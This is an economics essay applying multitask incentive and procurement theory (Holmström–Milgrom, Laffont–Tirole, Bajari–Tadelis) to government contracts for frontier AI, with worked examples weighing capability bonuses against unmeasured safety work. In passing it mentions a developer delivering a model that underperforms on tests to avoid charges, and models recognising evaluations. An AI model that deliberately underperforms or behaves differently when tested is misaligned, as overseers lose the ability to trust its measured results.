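When g is 0.5, the best rate is zero. If the buyer sets it at 0.67 instead, capability effort rises from 0.67 to 1.56 and safety effort falls to 0.22. The buyer's benefit stays at 2.00, because the 0.89 it gains in capability offsets what it loses on safety. But the contractor's effort costs 0.30 more and the risk premium is 0.11, so the bonus reduces total surplus by 0.41. If one unit of surplus is $100 million, the loss is $41 million. The buyer would probably still regard the contract as a success, because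 test scores would have more than doubled and nobody can see the decline in safety.

Better capability tests make this mistake worse. As the noise falls toward zero, the one-task formula raises the rate toward 1, the full value of capability effort. At a rate of 1, the contractor does two units of capability work and no safety work, and the surplus is 2.00. The correct rate is still zero, because the numerator in its formula is zero however precise the test is. A project that spent heavily on better capability tests, and raised its bonuses because it trusted the scores, could end up with a lower surplus than before.

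With complements the buyer can err in the other direction. If g is −0.5, the best rate is 1.45, which is more than a unit of capability effort is worth to the buyer on its own. The extra payment is worthwhile because each unit of capability effort brings half a unit of safety effort with it. A flat fee, chosen out of caution, would cost the project 1.94. (Leaving out the square in the formula would give a rate of 1.14.)

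The value of g at which the best rate is zero depends on how highly the buyer values safety. The rate is zero when C12/C22 equals B1/B2, which here means g = ½. If the buyer valued safety effort and capability effort equally, the best rate at g = 0.5 would be 0.36. If it valued safety effort three times as much, the formula would give −0.36, meaning that the buyer should charge the contractor for each point it scores. Holmström and Milgrom allow for negative rates but note that a contractor would lower its score to avoid the charge if it could easily do so. An AI developer can, by delivering a model that does worse on a test than it is able to. In that case the buyer should stop at zero, which makes a flat fee the best contract over a range of values of g instead of at a single point.

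A flat fee is still far from ideal. If the buyer could see and direct both kinds of effort, it would ask for the same 0.67 of capability work but 2.67 of safety work, and the surplus would be 4.67. Choosing the right α avoids some damage, but the buyer still gets only a quarter of the safety effort it wants. To get more, it has to change something other than α, for instance by restricting competing work or separating the tasks.

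### When any bonus is too much

Holmström and Milgrom's first proposition covers the extreme case in which the best rate is always zero, and it comes from a puzzle about home remodelling. Builders are often late, which can be very disruptive, yet few homeowners' contracts include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial contracts often do. Holmström and Milgrom think this is because commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check quality. A homeowner who cannot check quality would be paying the builder to rush. They also suggest that homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would nullify the deadline.

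The proposition needs three conditions, given here for an AI contract:

- The contractor can move effort freely between capability and safety, so that its cost depends only on the total.
- It is happy to do some total amount of work, T, without a bonus.
- The model is worthless to the buyer if no safety work goes into it.

The proof that a flat fee is then best, whatever the contractor's attitude to risk, compares the possible rates.

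With a flat fee, nobody bears any risk, and the contractor does T units of work without caring how it divides them. It uses whichever division the buyer asks for, so the project gets the most valuable combination that T units can produce.

An hour of capability work takes the contractor as much effort as an hour of safety work. If the reward rate for capability is positive, however small, the hour of capability work earns more, so the contractor does no safety work. The AI model it builds is then worthless, even though the contractor has put in at least as much effort as before.

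With a negative rate, the contractor does no capability work. The buyer could get the same result by paying a flat fee and asking for no capability work, so a negative rate has no advantage.

Suppose a developer has ten interchangeable teams, and the value of the AI model is the number of teams on capability multiplied by the number on safety. Under a flat fee, the buyer asks for five teams on each, and the value is 25. If the buyer instead pays one dollar per capability point, the developer puts all ten teams on capability, and the value is zero.

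No real company would reorganise itself for a dollar, which shows how much the first condition matters. Someone who investigates deceptive behaviour in models is not equally good at making training runs faster, so the company loses some output by moving her. The worked example allows for such losses, and in it a small bonus does only a little damage. But a developer's most flexible resource may be its chips, which can run a safety experiment one day and a training run the next, so the proposition might be fairly close to the truth for computing time.

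Whether the third condition holds depends partly on politics. It holds if the government would never deploy a model it could not trust. But a government that believes it is losing a race might deploy the model anyway, and would then put a positive value on capability without safety. The proof would no longer apply, though the general formula might still give a low rate.

### Will the contractor do safety work without a bonus?

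Like the teaching example, both results assume that the contractor does some of the unmeasured work for its own reasons. The worked example can show what happens when those reasons weaken.

Replace the term −t2 in the cost function with −m·t2. The number m is the strength of the contractor's unpaid motive for safety work, and so far it has been 1. With g at 0.5 and a flat fee, safety effort is

t2 = (m − 0.5) / 0.75

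or zero if m is 0.5 or less. A contractor with m at 1 does 0.67 units of safety work. At 0.75 it does half as much, and at 0.5 it does none, because its own reasons for pursuing capability already take up all the effort it is willing to make.

When m is 0.5 or less, the contractor does no safety work for a bonus to displace. The buyer should then go back to the one-task rate of 0.67, which gives a surplus of 1.83 instead of the 1.50 from a flat fee. The flat fee becomes the better contract only when m rises above about 0.66. Between 0.5 and 0.66, the strong bonus is still best, even though it eliminates the small amount of safety work the contractor would otherwise have done.

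So the best rate jumps from zero to 0.67 as the contractor's motives weaken, rather than rising gradually. The formula doesn't show this jump because m does not appear in it. Holmström and Milgrom derive the formula only for a contractor that puts some effort into every task, and a buyer has to check that condition separately. Two officials who agree about the tests, the noise and the value of safety could recommend opposite contracts because one trusts the developer a little more. I doubt anyone can estimate m closely enough to settle such a dispute by calculation.

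Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, studied what a buyer should do when some contractors care about the work itself. In their model a project either succeeds or fails, and the probability of success equals the contractor's effort, e, which costs it e²/2. Success is worth π to the buyer. It is also worth θ to the contractor, apart from any money, if the contractor shares the buyer's aims. The buyer can pay a bonus, b, for success, but it cannot push the contractor's pay below some minimum. The contractor chooses e = b + θ, so motivation and money are perfect substitutes. If the contractor has no attractive offers elsewhere, the buyer's best bonus is

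b = (π − θ)/2

or zero if the contractor cares about success at least as much as the buyer does. With π at 0.4, a contractor that cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.2 and makes an effort of 0.2. One with θ at 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.1 and makes an effort of 0.3. One with θ at 0.4 needs no bonus and makes an effort of 0.4. The buyer pays the least to the contractor that works hardest, so choosing the right contractor can be worth more than designing the right bonus.

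This pattern can mislead anyone who compares companies for evidence. A survey might find that the developers with the weakest bonuses do the most safety work. In Besley and Ghatak's model, that would be due entirely to selection, and cutting a money-minded developer's bonus would only reduce its effort.

In Besley and Ghatak's model, good offers elsewhere raise the bonus, even for a devoted contractor. Suppose the minimum pay is zero and the contractor with θ at 0.4 could get 0.125 from other work. The buyer then offers a bonus of 0.1 to keep it. This is relevant to leading AI developers, which have excellent alternatives. The buyer in the model prefers a bonus to a higher fixed fee because there is only one task and the bonus increases effort on it. A buyer worried about safety work should match the outside offer with a larger fixed fee instead.

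Besley and Ghatak also let the buyer adjust the mission. If the buyer and contractor disagree about the project's purpose, a compromise can raise the contractor's motivation and reduce the bonus it needs. A public project might, for example, let the developer's safety researchers choose some of their own questions. But Besley and Ghatak warn that outsiders who impose a new mission can demotivate the people doing the work. A developer's safety staff might care less about a model once they learn it is for the military.

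### Bonuses that travel, and bonuses that discourage

A company that receives a flat fee may still tie its workers' pay to measured results. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015) models firms whose workers have one measured task and one unmeasured task, such as cooperation or long-term investment. Workers put effort into the unmeasured task only out of their own motivation, and the cost function has the same kind of interaction term as the worked example. Stronger pay for the measured task therefore reduces effort on the unmeasured one.

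The firms in Bénabou and Tirole's model know this, but they also have to compete for talented workers they cannot directly identify. A steep bonus attracts the most productive workers, who expect to earn it, and puts off the less productive. When competition is intense, firms offer their most productive workers bonuses that are too steep for the good of the work. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so a developer on a flat fee might still pay its engineers for benchmark results. The buyer's choice of α would then have little effect on the people who decide what to work on.

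The buyer could cap staff bonuses in the contract. In the simplest version of Bénabou and Tirole's model, with perfect competition and a cap on every firm, this restores the best outcome. But a cap can do harm if firms respond with less efficient rewards, such as more freedom to take outside work. A cap in one public contract would also let rival developers hire away the best people. At the least, the buyer should ask how the contractor pays the teams on the project before concluding that the incentives are weak.

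In all of these models, a bonus diverts the contractor's effort but doesn't change its motives. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, considered whether a bonus can also weaken those motives. They cite an experiment in which some students were paid to work on an interesting puzzle and others were not. In a later free period, the unpaid students played with the puzzle significantly more. They also cite a survey in Swiss cantons where the government was considering a nuclear waste site. Support for having the site nearby fell by half when the government offered compensation.

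Bénabou and Tirole explain such results by what a reward reveals. An employer often knows more than a new worker about how hard or unpleasant a job is. If it offers a large bonus, the worker may reasonably conclude that the job is bad, or that the employer doubts he would do it otherwise. A weak incentive can therefore signal trust. These inferences hold only if the employer knows something the worker doesn't and is more inclined to offer rewards when what it knows is discouraging. If it offers them when what it knows is encouraging, a bonus can strengthen motivation.

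Those conditions fit an AI contract poorly, at least for the company as a whole. The developer usually knows far more than the government about how difficult the work is and how dangerous the model might be. The government might still have secret intelligence about threats or undisclosed plans for the model, and a surprisingly large bonus could then alarm the developer's staff. The conditions fit better between managers and junior researchers. Even a modest effect could matter. In the worked example, if a bonus of 0.67 also lowered m from 1 to 0.9, safety effort would fall from 0.22 to 0.09.

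### A developer that wants only profit

In the profit-oriented part of Besley and Ghatak's economy, workers get no satisfaction from the mission, and employers must always offer incentive pay to get any effort. A private AI company may be like that.

Even so, a strong capability bonus does not automatically follow. Besley and Ghatak recommend paying an unmotivated contractor for success, but their buyer can see whether the project succeeded. Here the buyer can see success at capability but not at safety, so strong pay would get it a capable model from a company with no interest in making that model safe. If the buyer believes that m is close to zero, it may be more sensible to find another contractor or put its own people in charge of the safety work.

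A company can also have a high m without being idealistic, because it wants to protect its reputation and avoid lawsuits. These motives are strongest for failures that customers notice and can trace to the developer, such as leaked data or bad medical advice. They are much weaker for a hidden flaw that might matter only once, years later, in a model that the government runs in secret. So m probably varies a good deal across safety tasks, and a buyer could judge it better task by task than by asking whether the company is trustworthy.

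The buyer also cannot assume that a flat fee will make the contractor indifferent to how it divides its work. An AI developer usually prefers capability work, because better capabilities also help it sell other products. The proof of the first proposition relies on the contractor being indifferent under a flat fee and therefore doing what the buyer prefers. Even a small commercial advantage from capability work acts like a small bonus, and under the proposition's conditions a small bonus is enough to remove all the safety work. Setting α at zero removes the buyer's part of the reward but leaves this commercial advantage in place.

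### Why the pay is a straight line

So far we have assumed that the contract pays a fixed sum plus a rate per point, which the buyer chooses. Real contracts often use thresholds instead. A buyer might pay $500 million if the model scores 80 by December and nothing if it scores 79.

Thresholds are easy to game over time. A contractor that reaches 80 in June has no further reason to improve the model. One that is at 60 in November will either give up or try something reckless, since it has nothing to lose. A straight-line reward avoids both problems because each additional point earns the same amount, whatever has happened so far.

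Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, proved that no pay formula does better than a straight line when the contractor can keep adjusting its effort. The proof also assumes that results move in frequent, small random steps and that the contractor's attitude to risk does not depend on its wealth. They attribute the result partly to the contractor's freedom to adjust, which lets it exploit complicated pay rules. The result also justifies their simpler 1991 model, in which the contractor chooses its effort once and the buyer may use only a straight line. Together, those two assumptions give the same answer as the richer model, though each looks arbitrary on its own. Edmans and Gabaix (2009), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, later found similarly simple contracts without requiring that attitude to risk be independent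 of wealth.

The condition about small steps is the one that should worry a buyer of frontier AI. Test scores may move in roughly that way during development, but a catastrophe is a single enormous loss that will probably never happen. There is no reason to think that a linear reward is the best way to deal with it.

An older idea, from the economist James Mirrlees, seems better suited to such events. Holmström summarises it in his slides: punishing very rare failures very severely can come close to the ideal outcome. Suppose results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 if the contractor works hard and on 0 if it shirks. A result below −2 is about 17 times as likely if the contractor shirks, and a result below −4 is about 110 times as likely. By punishing only the worst results, the buyer can deter shirking while almost never punishing a contractor that worked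 hard. Holmström adds that this invites gaming once the contractor can adjust its effort over time.

With AI, the punishment would also have to be larger than any developer could pay. Suppose proper care costs the developer $200 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.02% to 0.01%. A fine would have to be at least $2 trillion to make the care worthwhile, since 0.01% of $2 trillion is $200 million. But any fine above what the company owns has no additional effect. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2008) describe the same difficulty for factories, hospitals and banks in *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*. Because their liability is limited, these organizations can't be made to bear the full cost of their rare accidents, so they have less reason to prevent them.

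In *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010) worked out the best contract for such a case, and it is far from linear. The contractor gets paid only after a long enough period without losses. A loss stops the payments, further losses stop new investment, and a long bad record shrinks the business. A public buyer could copy parts of this by holding back some of the fee for several years, or by giving a developer with serious incidents a smaller share of the next project. These measures would be less useful against a disaster so large that there is no next project.

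The buyer can still account for catastrophes when it sets the capability bonus by including them in B2, the value of one more unit of safety effort. If that unit lowers the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.02 percentage points, it is worth $200 million, even though no test will detect the change. If a unit of capability effort is worth $100 million, the ratio is two to one, as in the worked example. An official who thinks the possible loss is $3 trillion should use six to one, and with g at 0.5 the formula would then give a rate well below zero. Since the contractor could respond to a negative rate by lowering its scores, the practical choice would again be a flat fee.

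## Set the contractor's share of the cost: the Laffont and Tirole model

A flat fee removes the contract's reward for capability, but the buyer still has to decide who pays for the work. A cost-plus contract gives the contractor little reason to economise, while a fixed price encourages it to cut spending, including on safety. Laffont and Tirole worked out how to share the cost when the buyer doesn't know what the project ought to cost, and how the answer changes when the buyer also can't check quality.

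### A buyer that sees only the bill

Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, studied a government that deals with a single company. In the simplest case it buys one project, which costs

C = c − e

Here c is what the project would cost if the company made no effort to save money, and e is the amount its effort saves. The company knows c, its *type*, before it signs. The buyer sees only the final cost, C, so it can't tell an efficient company that wasted money from an inefficient one that worked hard. Effort is a burden to the company, and each further dollar of savings is harder to achieve than the last.

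The buyer may use any payment rule the company will accept. The best rule is a menu of contracts, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains. The company announces the cost it expects and receives a lump sum. The buyer also pays a share of any overrun above that figure, or takes back the same share of any saving. Both the lump sum and the share depend on the announcement. A company that announces a low cost bears most or all of an overrun, while one that announces a high cost bears less. The buyer sets the lump sums so that each company does best by announcing the cost it really expects.

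In an invented example, a training run would cost a low-cost developer $940 million and a high-cost developer $1,000 million before any effort to save. The buyer thinks the two equally likely. Saving e million dollars costs either developer (e²/200) million dollars, mostly in the time of engineers who could be doing other work. The contractor's share of each extra dollar of cost is k, which is 0 under cost-plus and 1 under a fixed price. The contractor keeps k of each dollar it saves, so it stops when saving one more dollar would cost it k dollars, which happens at e = 100k. Under a fixed price it saves $100 million at a cost to itself of $50 million, and under cost-plus it saves nothing.

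The buyer needs the model whichever developer it deals with, and wants to pay as little as possible. The table compares five ways of paying, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Contract | Payment to low-cost developer | Payment to high-cost developer | Average payment | Low-cost developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus | 940 | 1,000 | 970 | 0 |
| Fixed price | 950 | 950 | 950 | 60 |
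| Same shared contract for both (k = 0.7) | 936.5 | 954.5 | 945.5 | 42 |
| Choice of cost-plus or a fixed price | 890 | 1,000 | 945 | 0 |
| Best menu of two contracts | 914 | 968 | 941 | 24 |

A high-cost developer will not accept a fixed price below $950 million, because it would spend $900 million and its effort would cost another $50 million. A low-cost developer would accept $890 million, so at a price of $950 million it gets an information rent of $60 million. A cost-plus contract leaves no rent, but neither developer cuts its costs, and the buyer pays $20 million more on average than under the fixed price.

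The best menu offers a fixed price of $914 million or a contract that pays $392 million plus 60 percent of the actual cost. A high-cost developer would lose $36 million at the fixed price, so it takes the shared contract and breaks even. A low-cost developer would earn $24 million from either contract, so adding a dollar to the fixed price is enough to make it choose the fixed-price contract.

To see where the 60 percent comes from, suppose the buyer raises the high-cost developer's share, k, a little. That developer then saves more money. But a low-cost developer could take the same contract, and since its costs are $60 million lower, it would keep k times $60 million as profit. The buyer has to leave it at least that much on the fixed price. If p is the probability that the developer is low-cost and Δ is the cost gap, the gain and the loss balance when

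(1 − p) × 100(1 − k) = pΔ

which gives

k = 1 − pΔ / [100(1 − p)]

With p at 0.5 and Δ at 60, k is 0.4, and the buyer reimburses the other 60 percent.

The low-cost developer's contract involves no such trade-off, because the buyer weakens a contract's incentives only to make it less tempting to a more efficient developer, and there is none. The buyer can therefore offer this developer a fixed price, which gives it the full incentive to save. Laffont and Tirole proved the same for a continuous range of types. The most efficient type gets a fixed price, every other type bears only part of its cost, and all but the least efficient earn some rent. As the Academy points out, unnecessarily high costs are therefore not proof that the buyer wrote a bad contract.

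A real buyer would struggle to design a full menu but may not need one. The Academy cites William Rogerson's result that, if types are evenly spread and the cost of effort is quadratic, a choice between cost-plus and one fixed price captures at least three quarters of the surplus from the best menu. Compared with cost-plus alone, this simple choice saves $25 million in the example, and the best menu saves $29 million.

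### How much the rent argument proves

The best share depends heavily on what the buyer knows. If the cost gap were $20 million instead of $60 million, the high-cost developer's share would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. If the gap stayed at $60 million but the buyer thought the developer was 60 percent likely to be low-cost, the high-cost developer's share would fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

The best share for the contractor also depends on how much the buyer minds paying a profit. The buyer in the example counts every dollar of profit as a loss. Laffont and Tirole's government counts the company's profit as a gain to society and objects to paying it only because the taxes that fund it damage the economy. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, such a government would set the share at 0.86. So for a government that cares about total welfare, information rent alone may justify only a modest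 move away from fixed prices.

The Academy notes that competitive bidding and comparison with similar companies justify stronger cost incentives because they reduce the buyer's uncertainty. Neither would help a buyer of frontier AI much, because only a few companies could do the work and a training run several times larger than any before it has no close comparison.

The menu also relies on the buyer keeping its word. Suppose the same developer will later do a second, identical training run. If a low-cost developer takes the fixed price for the first run, the buyer learns that its costs are low and can offer $890 million for the second, which leaves no profit. If it takes the shared contract instead, it still earns $24 million on the first run, and the buyer then believes its costs are high and offers $950 million for the second, which leaves it $60 million. The developer will therefore hide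 its efficiency. According to the Academy, a buyer that can credibly commit to both contracts in advance does best by offering the same menu twice. A government with annual budgets and regular elections may find that commitment hard to make.

### Quality the buyer cannot verify

So far, we have assumed that a cheaper project is a better one. Laffont and Tirole dropped that assumption in *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries* (1991) and returned to the subject in chapter 4 of their 1993 book, *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation*. They assumed that quality costs money and that nobody can specify it in an enforceable contract. The best cost share then depends on when customers find out how good the product is.

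Customers can judge the quality of a *search good*, such as a chair, before they buy it. They buy more when its quality is higher, so sales are a measure of quality. The buyer can reward the contractor for sales to get quality, and use the cost share to control cost. A strong concern for quality may still change the cost share. The contractor should bear more of the cost if better quality makes it worth producing more units, because a saving on each unit is then worth more in total, and less if better quality goes with fewer units.

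An *experience good* is a product whose quality customers learn only after buying it, such as a restaurant meal, so its current sales don't indicate its quality. This leaves the buyer with only the cost share to encourage both high quality and low costs, and these goals conflict. A contractor that bears more of its costs has more reason to avoid waste, but also more reason to save money by lowering quality. A buyer that cares a great deal about the quality of an experience good should therefore choose low-powered incentives, under which the contractor bears little of the cost.

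The supplier's patience changes this result. An impatient supplier can cut quality today and ignore the customers it will lose tomorrow. A patient one has its own reason to keep quality up, so the buyer can give it a stronger incentive to cut costs. (A 2020 online record of *Provision of quality and power of incentive schemes in regulated industries* garbles this by running two sentences of the abstract together, so that concern for quality appears to call for stronger incentives. In the model, concern for quality weakens the best incentive for an experience good, and patience strengthens it.)

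Patience can help only if the contractor expects to profit from future business. A company that is paid its exact costs and almost no fee loses very little when the buyer doesn't renew its contract. Low-powered pay should therefore include a comfortable fixed fee, which gives the contractor a reason to protect the relationship without rewarding any particular saving.

### What kind of good is AI safety?

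An AI model's capability is close to a search good, meaning one whose quality buyers can judge before they buy. A government can test a model before accepting it, and private customers can try one for an afternoon.

Some kinds of safety, such as protection against data leaks and bad medical advice, are experience goods because customers will probably notice a failure within weeks. A developer that plans to stay in business for many years has good reason to prevent such failures, so the risk of them does not by itself justify very weak cost incentives.

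A public buyer will find it harder to learn how well a developer prevents the most worrying harms. By the earlier estimate, showing whether developers are careful would take hundreds of contract-years of accident records. Protection against rare disasters is close to what economists call a *credence good*, a product whose quality customers cannot judge even after using it. Even a very patient developer gains little reputation from guarding against an accident that probably would not have happened anyway. The exception for patient suppliers therefore gives the buyer little reason to use a strong cost incentive here. The weak reputational motive also limits what reimbursement can achieve, because the contractor may spend little on safety even when the buyer pays most of the bill.

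Safety would become more like a search good if outside evaluators learned to measure the chance of serious harm reliably before delivery. The buyer could then reward safety directly and let the contractor bear more of the cost. Current tests are some way from being that reliable, especially when models can recognise them.

### A worked example with safety

The following example does not come from Laffont and Tirole. Amounts are in millions of dollars. Spending s on safety produces benefits worth 20√s, so each further dollar does less good than the last. The contractor receives 20 percent of those benefits, through its reputation or because its staff care. It bears a share k of all costs. As before, saving e takes effort that costs it e²/200. The buyer cannot tell safety spending from other spending in the accounts, so it must reimburse both at the same rate.

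The contractor chooses s to make 0.2 × 20√s − ks as large as possible. It stops when another dollar of safety spending brings it exactly k in benefits:

2/√s = k, so s = 4/k²

It still chooses e = 100k. The total surplus is the value of safety minus what it costs, plus the savings minus the cost of the effort behind them:

20√s − s + e − e²/200 = 40/k − 4/k² + 100k − 50k²

| Contractor's share, k | Safety spending | Net value of safety | Net value of cost-cutting | Total surplus |
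|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed price) | 4 | 36 | 50 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 64 | 37.5 | 101.5 |
| 0.22 | 83 | 99 | 20 | 119 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 118 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Under a fixed price, the contractor spends only $4 million on safety, although $100 million would be ideal. Surplus peaks when the contractor bears about 22 percent of the cost. If the buyer could direct the work itself, it would get $100 million of safety spending and $100 million of savings, for a surplus of $150 million, but no cost share achieves both.

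Safety spending is right when the contractor's share of the cost equals its share of the benefit, 20 percent here. The best k is slightly higher because a higher k also encourages savings. Below 20 percent the contractor overspends. At 10 percent it spends $400 million on safety work worth $400 million, which leaves no net benefit, and under a pure cost-plus contract nothing in the example would limit its spending. So a pure cost-plus contract isn't the best choice even in this case, which suits reimbursement well.

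The best share depends heavily on the value of safety. If safety spending were worth half as much, 10√s, the best share would rise to about 0.9, close to a fixed price. At 14√s, the share would hardly matter, since surplus would stay between $67 million and $70 million for any share from 0.25 to 1.

The advice to give the most efficient type a fixed price is also weaker when the buyer can't observe safety work. A low-cost developer that keeps every dollar it saves has no more reason to protect safety than a high-cost one. A menu of contracts may also attract the wrong contractor. Suppose the buyer lets developers choose between bearing 22 percent of the cost and taking a fixed price, and two developers differ only in that one gets 20 percent of the benefits of safety and the other gets none. The second would accept a fixed price about $14 million lower than the first would, because it has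 no safety programme to lose, while the first would have to give up most of a programme that the buyer was largely paying for. A developer that volunteers for a low fixed price may therefore be efficient, or it may not intend to do the safety work.

### Care over accidents

In *Regulation, Moral Hazard and Insurance of Environmental Risks*, Laffont (1995) applied the cost model to environmental accidents. He examined how high-powered cost incentives can conflict with care when a regulated monopoly can work on both lowering its costs and taking care. His analysis also covers companies that cannot pay for all the damage they cause, companies that dislike risk, and companies regulated by several authorities. Environmental accidents are closer to the problem of AI safety than ordinary product quality is, because they harm people outside the contract.

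Laffont notes that competition alone can push a company to cut costs and take too much risk, even without pressure from the regulator. A contractor could therefore take too little care even if the government reimburses it generously, because it wants its engineers back on a commercial product before a rival releases one.

Hiriart and Martimort (2004) considered a buyer and a seller whose production could harm outsiders. The seller knows its costs better than the regulator does, nobody observes how much care it takes, and it cannot pay for more damage than its assets cover. The seller's only reward is the profit that the regulator must leave it to induce it to take care. This is another reason not to push down the fee on an AI contract, because once fines can go no higher, a company that earns nothing from the contract has little more to lose from an accident.

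### Complex projects and changing plans

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, also favour cost-plus contracts for complex projects, but because they make changes easier, not because quality is hidden. They drew on the private construction industry, where the buyer pays to prepare a design before work starts. A detailed design is more expensive for a complex building, so the buyer leaves gaps that the two sides have to fill later. Under a fixed price, they must negotiate the price of every change, whereas under cost-plus the buyer can ask for the change and pay the bill. A fixed price therefore suits a simple project, which can be designed in detail at less expense.

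Suppose a fixed price would save a net $50 million, as in the example, and each change to the project requires a renegotiation that costs $10 million in delays and legal work. The fixed price is then the worse choice if the project needs more than five changes. A frontier training run could easily need more than that, because its designers don't know in advance which methods will work at the new scale or what the model will do.

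Much safety work begins with this kind of surprise. The month of investigation in the opening example would have been a change of plan. Under a fixed price, the developer would have had to pay for it or negotiate while expensive chips sat idle. If the contract had reimbursed most of the cost, the developer could have told the buyer and started work. Bajari and Tadelis's argument probably strengthens the safety case for reimbursement, though they do not discuss safety.

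In a 1999 version of the paper, Bajari and Tadelis found that cost-plus is also better when finishing quickly is more valuable. A government that believes it is in a race would therefore have another reason to use it. They also concluded that a buyer should make the most complex products itself instead of buying them. For AI, that would favour the government doing the work itself, although few governments have the staff.

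Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimated from highway paving contracts that the costs of adapting to changes averaged about 10 percent of the winning bid. The distortions from private information and local market power were much smaller. Information rent, the main concern of the 1986 model, may therefore matter less in practice than the cost of changing a contract. Ten percent of a $1 billion training run would be $100 million, but the percentage may not apply to training a frontier model, which is far less routine than paving a road.

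Competitive bidding would not solve the problem either. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009), a study of private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000, suggests that auctions may work poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete and there are few bidders. A frontier AI project would meet all three conditions. Auctions can also discourage the buyer and the contractor from talking while the buyer is still designing the project, so the buyer loses the contractor's expertise. That loss would be serious for a buyer that knows less about AI safety than the developers do.

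### Does cost-plus breed waste?

One objection to reimbursing costs is that companies waste other people's money, and some of the evidence supports it. The Academy cites a study of French public transport by Philippe Gagnepain and Marc Ivaldi, who concluded that cost-plus contracts reduced social welfare because operators did too little to cut costs. They estimated that offering operators a choice between cost reimbursement and a fixed price could have raised welfare significantly.

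Telephone companies give a similar picture. Under price caps, which let a company keep what it saves, they charged lower rates on average and reported higher profits than under rules that tied prices to costs. The Academy cautions against taking such comparisons at face value. If efficient companies prefer high-powered contracts, as the 1986 model predicts, some of the difference would exist whatever the contract. (Service quality under price caps is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

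The waste is real, so the buyer has to weigh it against the safety it gains. In the worked example, lowering the contractor's share from 1 to 0.22 loses $30 million of net savings and gains $63 million of net safety value. If safety were worth half as much, the same change would still lose $30 million on cost but gain only about $16 million on safety, and the objection would hold. It should usually hold for standard purchases such as office software or ordinary cloud storage, where the buyer can specify what it wants and little of the value is hidden.

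Some waste is also easier to catch than missing safety work. An auditor can find an inflated invoice or idle chips charged to the project, but an investigation that never took place leaves no report to find. A buyer can therefore reasonably accept a greater risk of waste, which its auditors can reduce. The buyer should still make the contractor bear part of each extra dollar of cost, and it should set the fee as a fixed sum, because a fee of 10 percent of cost would pay the contractor to spend more.

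### Cheap safety is not the same as wanted safety

Reimbursement makes safety work cheaper for the contractor but doesn't make the contractor want it more. If the contractor in the worked example got none of the benefits of safety, it would spend nothing on safety at any positive share of the cost. Lowering its share, k, would then only encourage waste, so the best contract would be a fixed price, with a surplus of $50 million. Even at a share of zero, the contractor would be indifferent about whether to do safety work, and it might still prefer to keep its best people on something else.

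It might also spend the buyer's money on things it likes more. Suppose that spending q on capability is worth 20√q, and that the contractor receives 60 percent of this because a better model helps it sell other products. It still receives only 20 percent of the value of safety. Its spending is then

q = 36/k² and s = 4/k²

For every dollar it spends on safety, it spends nine on capability. Lowering k increases both amounts and leaves the ratio unchanged.

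A ceiling on the total budget would stop the overspending but not correct the ratio of capability spending to safety spending. With a ceiling of $200 million, the best split would be $100 million for each, worth $400 million in all. Once k is below about 0.45, the contractor reaches the ceiling and spends $180 million on capability and $20 million on safety, which together are worth $358 million. Reimbursing more of the cost would then not increase safety spending. To change the split, the buyer would have to reduce what the contractor gains from capability, increase what it gains from safety, or take away its control over the split.

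## Restrict competing work, separate tasks and assign ownership

Most of what a developer gains from capability comes from outside the contract. Even if a buyer offers no reward for test scores, the developer may still sell the same model, or a similar one, to thousands of companies. The developer's *outside return* is what it earns in other markets from the same effort. This return is the main difficulty in applying the case for weak rewards to AI.

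In the base example, with g at 0.5 and a flat fee, the contractor does 0.67 units each of capability and safety work. If private customers also pay it 0.5 for each unit of capability work, it behaves as if the buyer had offered a bonus of 0.5. Its capability work doubles to 1.33 units and its safety work halves to 0.33. If private customers pay 1 per unit, it does no safety work. To cancel a private payment of 0.5, the buyer would have to charge the contractor 0.5 for each unit of measured capability, which would again give it a reason to lower its test scores.

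### Public contracts are small beside private sales

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the contracts run for two years, so each company could earn at most about $100 million a year. A ceiling also does not commit the government to spending the money. When the weapons company Anduril signed an Army agreement capped at $20 billion, its president said "There's no money attached to it", according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026).

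The value of later deals is harder to establish. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes amendments to the four agreements and a contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but the papers it draws on are often heavily redacted. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give American public bodies a 40 percent discount on usage, with no minimum spend, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Anthropic estimates that this could save the government $1 billion. If so, public bodies would pay about $1.5 billion for usage with a list price of $2.5 billion, but nobody has verified the estimate. Because public bodies pay by usage, the deal also rewards Anthropic for whatever makes officials use the model more.

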